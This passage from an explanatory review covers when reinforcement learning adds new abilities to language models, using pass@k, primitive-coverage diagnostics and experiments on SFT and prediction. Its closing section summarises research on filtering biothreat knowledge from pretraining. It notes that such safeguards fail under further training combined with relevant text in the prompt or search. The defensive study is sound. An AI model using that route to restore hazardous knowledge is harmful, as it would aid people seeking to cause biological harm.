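In an artificial task, the model had to infer a sequence of actions from indirect clues and then apply it. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only slightly at first. It achieved more when the researchers removed misleading clues from the data, reduced the number of possible actions or supplied four times as many reinforcement learning problems. They caution that trial and error is easier in such a small environment than in real mathematics.

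*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a more favourable account of planning. It found that once models could carry out routine steps reliably, strategy became the main bottleneck, and they kept widening their range of strategies as training continued. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found some planning before any post-training, in the base version of Gemma-2-2B on some programming tasks, and concluded that instruction tuning refined this ability but did not create it.

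But "planning" in the Gemma study means that the model's internal representation of a later token influences the tokens before it, which is quite different from listing the steps of a solution. None of these experiments tests whether rewards can restore planning after it has been removed from a model, so it is still unclear whether planning must come first.

### Measuring whole solutions and separate parts

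In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu proposes two measurements to make before reinforcement learning. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete, correct solution, measured as pass@k at the largest affordable k. Primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each part when the tester supplies the intermediate result and names the next operation. If q₁ to qₘ are the success rates on the m parts, primitive coverage is the lowest of them:

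c = min(q₁, …, qₘ)

Qu uses the lowest rate because one unreliable part can spoil the whole solution. The two measurements together give a diagnosis.

| Whole solutions | Separate parts | Diagnosis | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common enough | Reliable | Amplification | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Rare | Reliable | Composition-limited | Teach combinations, or use easier problems or partial credit |
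| Rare | Unreliable | Acquisition-limited | Teach the missing parts |
| Common enough | Unreliable | Diagnostic mismatch | Check the list of parts and the tests |

How common correct answers must be depends on how many attempts the training run will make, so the developer should set the thresholds beforehand and check whether small changes to them alter the diagnosis. If the model solves the whole task but fails tests of its parts, the developer should read the successful answers. If they use another method, the list of parts was wrong. If they follow the listed steps, the tests of the separate parts are faulty. If their reasoning is invalid, the model has probably found a shortcut, and its success is unlikely to transfer.

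Qu's task illustrates the procedure. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Suppose a problem asks for F, then G, then F, starting from 52846. A program computes the reference solution: 28465, then 58465, then 84655. The developer samples 64 answers, and all are wrong, so support is low.

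The developer then tests F and G separately. The model is right 99% of the time when asked only to apply F to 52846, and 96% of the time when asked only to apply G to 28465. Primitive coverage is therefore 96%, and the problem is composition-limited.

A further test, the handoff curve, shows where in a solution the model fails. The developer gives the model the first t steps and records how often it finishes correctly. Suppose it succeeds 0% of the time with no help, 2% when given the steps up to 28465, and 97% when given the steps up to 58465. It finishes reliably only when one operation remains, so it has probably learned to stop after one. More practice on F and G wouldn't help, and examples with two operations would be a sensible next step.

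### Why mastering every part was not enough

To test the framework, Qu trained three small models to different points. Some versions learned only F and others learned both operations. Some also received 100 or 300 worked examples that combined F and G. Every version had the same 150 GRPO updates, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. The test problems had two to four operations. The table shows the percentage pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning. The later scores are averages over three runs.

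| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

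The versions that had learned F and G separately performed each almost perfectly, but solved none of the test problems in 9,600 attempts. Training on single operations had probably taught them to stop after one, since a model that chained nearly perfect operations would solve almost every problem. Both Qwen models stayed at zero because they had no successes to learn from.

A hundred examples of combinations were enough to change this, raising the scores to between 5% and 55% before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised them to between 31% and 98%. For Qwen3, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) also rose, from 18% to 48%, so training did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

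Gemma improved even without those examples. Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, although it had solved none of the test problems. If it solved each of the six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. A developer should therefore check whether the model ever solves the problems that reinforcement learning will use, as well as those in a separate test set.

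The results also support teaching each operation on its own. With 100 combined examples, the models that had also learned G separately improved during reinforcement learning, while those that had learned only F stayed at zero. Knowing both operations made the same examples far more useful, though these models had also received extra training on G.

But primitive coverage failed as a predictor in one case. After 300 combined examples, the models that had never practised G alone still scored 0% or 1% when asked to perform only G. The protocol would classify these models as acquisition-limited, yet reinforcement learning improved them substantially. They had learned G only inside longer problems, and some of their complete solutions used it correctly. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that primitive coverage adds any predictive power beyond support. For now, primitive coverage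 is more useful for deciding what to teach a model that can't produce whole solutions than for predicting what reinforcement learning will do.

### When a better score predicts a worse result

Many developers choose which model to train with reinforcement learning by comparing accuracy after SFT. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They varied the SFT, applied GRPO and measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

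Repeating the same examples made accuracy after SFT a misleading guide to accuracy after reinforcement learning. Eight passes through the data gave higher accuracy than two after SFT, but lower accuracy after reinforcement learning. SFT substantially improved Qwen3-4B's scores but lowered its final result. Choosing the shortest worked solutions had a similar effect, because models learned them quickly and then gained less from rewards.

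Average accuracy doesn't show how successes are spread across problems. Suppose model A always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while model B solves every problem on 30% of its attempts. Model A has the higher pass@1 (50% against 30%), but its attempts at any one problem all get the same reward, so they give GRPO no training signal. Model B's pass@64 is practically 100%, and most groups of its attempts at a problem contain both successes and failures.

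Kang and colleagues compared pass@1 with two other predictors, pass@64 and the next-token loss on worked solutions held out from SFT. The table shows how closely each predictor's ranking of the models matched their ranking by final accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What differed in SFT | Starting model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
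| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The loss on held-out solutions works only for comparing models trained on the same kind of examples, since training on different examples may raise it for reasons unrelated to skill. Pass@64 avoids that problem but requires many more samples. Both predictors rank versions of one starting model on mathematics, which is easier than comparing unrelated models. Pass@k may also be a test of readiness during pretraining that takes little compute, since Bansal and colleagues found that pretraining checkpoints with higher pass@k generally had higher pass@k after reinforcement learning.

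A base model may score badly on open-ended tasks only because it can't yet follow instructions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, instead test whether it ranks the better of two prepared answers higher. These scores correlated at about 0.9 with the performance of the models' instruction-tuned versions, while multiple-choice knowledge tests were weak predictors. In a trial with reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model that had scored higher on this test outperformed one with 7 billion, but one pair of models is little evidence.

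### No agreed list of basic skills

For strings, the researcher decides what counts as a basic skill, but ordinary problems can usually be solved with more than one set of skills. The AIME problem described earlier asks for whole-number solutions of 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. One solver might factor the expression. Another might use the quadratic formula, simplify the square root to 17y and get the same two lines, x = 3y/4 and x = −2y/3, so a model that fails a test of factoring may still solve the problem.

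The developer also chooses how finely to divide a task into parts. Counting the solutions on one line could be a single skill, or it could be split into testing divisibility, counting and checking the limits. Finer lists tend to give lower primitive coverage even if the model is no worse. For example, if a model performs each of ten parts correctly 90% of the time and the developer tests each part 20 times, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 80%, just by chance.

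Researchers disagree about what kind of thing a basic skill is. Yuan and colleagues treat it as an operation, while Gandhi and colleagues treat the important prerequisites as habits. In *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use "primitive" to mean a pattern of reasoning, such as working from the top down. They have a teacher model analyze a student model's failed attempts, devise patterns that would correct them and write examples for SFT. They report better results after reinforcement learning on arithmetic and logic puzzles. Li and colleagues use twelve categories for open-ended answers, including factual accuracy, format and safety.

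A universal list of prerequisite skills may not be possible if useful patterns depend on the student's mistakes, as Yao and colleagues assume in their method. A developer can still use a rough list for one model and one kind of task, then check it by teaching the model a skill it seems to lack and measuring whether it produces whole solutions more often.

### Forecasting gains and leaving knowledge out

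The most precise forecast of whether a model will learn a rare behaviour is the expected number of groups of attempts with at least one success, which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used for their puzzles. A run had a one-in-ten chance of learning the behaviour with about 10 such groups, an even chance with 35, and a nine-in-ten chance with about 80. For example, 10,000 groups of eight attempts, with a success rate of one in 2,000, should produce about 40 such groups, giving the run a slightly better than even chance. For the same total number of attempts, larger groups made learning less likely, because extra successes in one group add little.

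The forecast must count how often the model succeeds at the general skill, not at each specific use of it. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from other obstacles to switch when the usual tool failed. Similarly, Gemma went from no successes in 9,600 test attempts to succeeding nearly half the time. A developer who tests only before reinforcement learning could therefore miss a capability that training will add.

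Forecasting which individual problems will improve is harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) studied 18 trained versions of two small base models, using problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts. Different training runs from the same base model tended to improve the same problems, so the gains were predictable in principle. But the best signals available before training, including the success rates of the base model and a larger model, explained only 30% of the predictable variation for one base model and 24% for the other.

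Gains in an existing trained version better predicted the results of a new run, but a developer training a base model for the first time has no such version. Labels for topic, number of steps and other problem features explained only 2% of the variation. The two base models also tended to improve on different problems. The skills a model lacks therefore depend much more on the model than on the type of problem, which is another reason to doubt that one list of skills will suit every model.

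Because prior facts matter, leaving some of them out of pretraining may also limit dangerous capabilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting models knew much less about the subject, with no apparent loss of general ability. They remained resistant to learning it through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, while earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps.

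These attacks used next-token training, which supplies the missing facts directly. A right-or-wrong reward gives a model much less information, so it seems even less likely to restore those facts, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and an agent with a search tool could find such passages itself. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried, including filtering, withstood further training combined with relevant text in the prompt.
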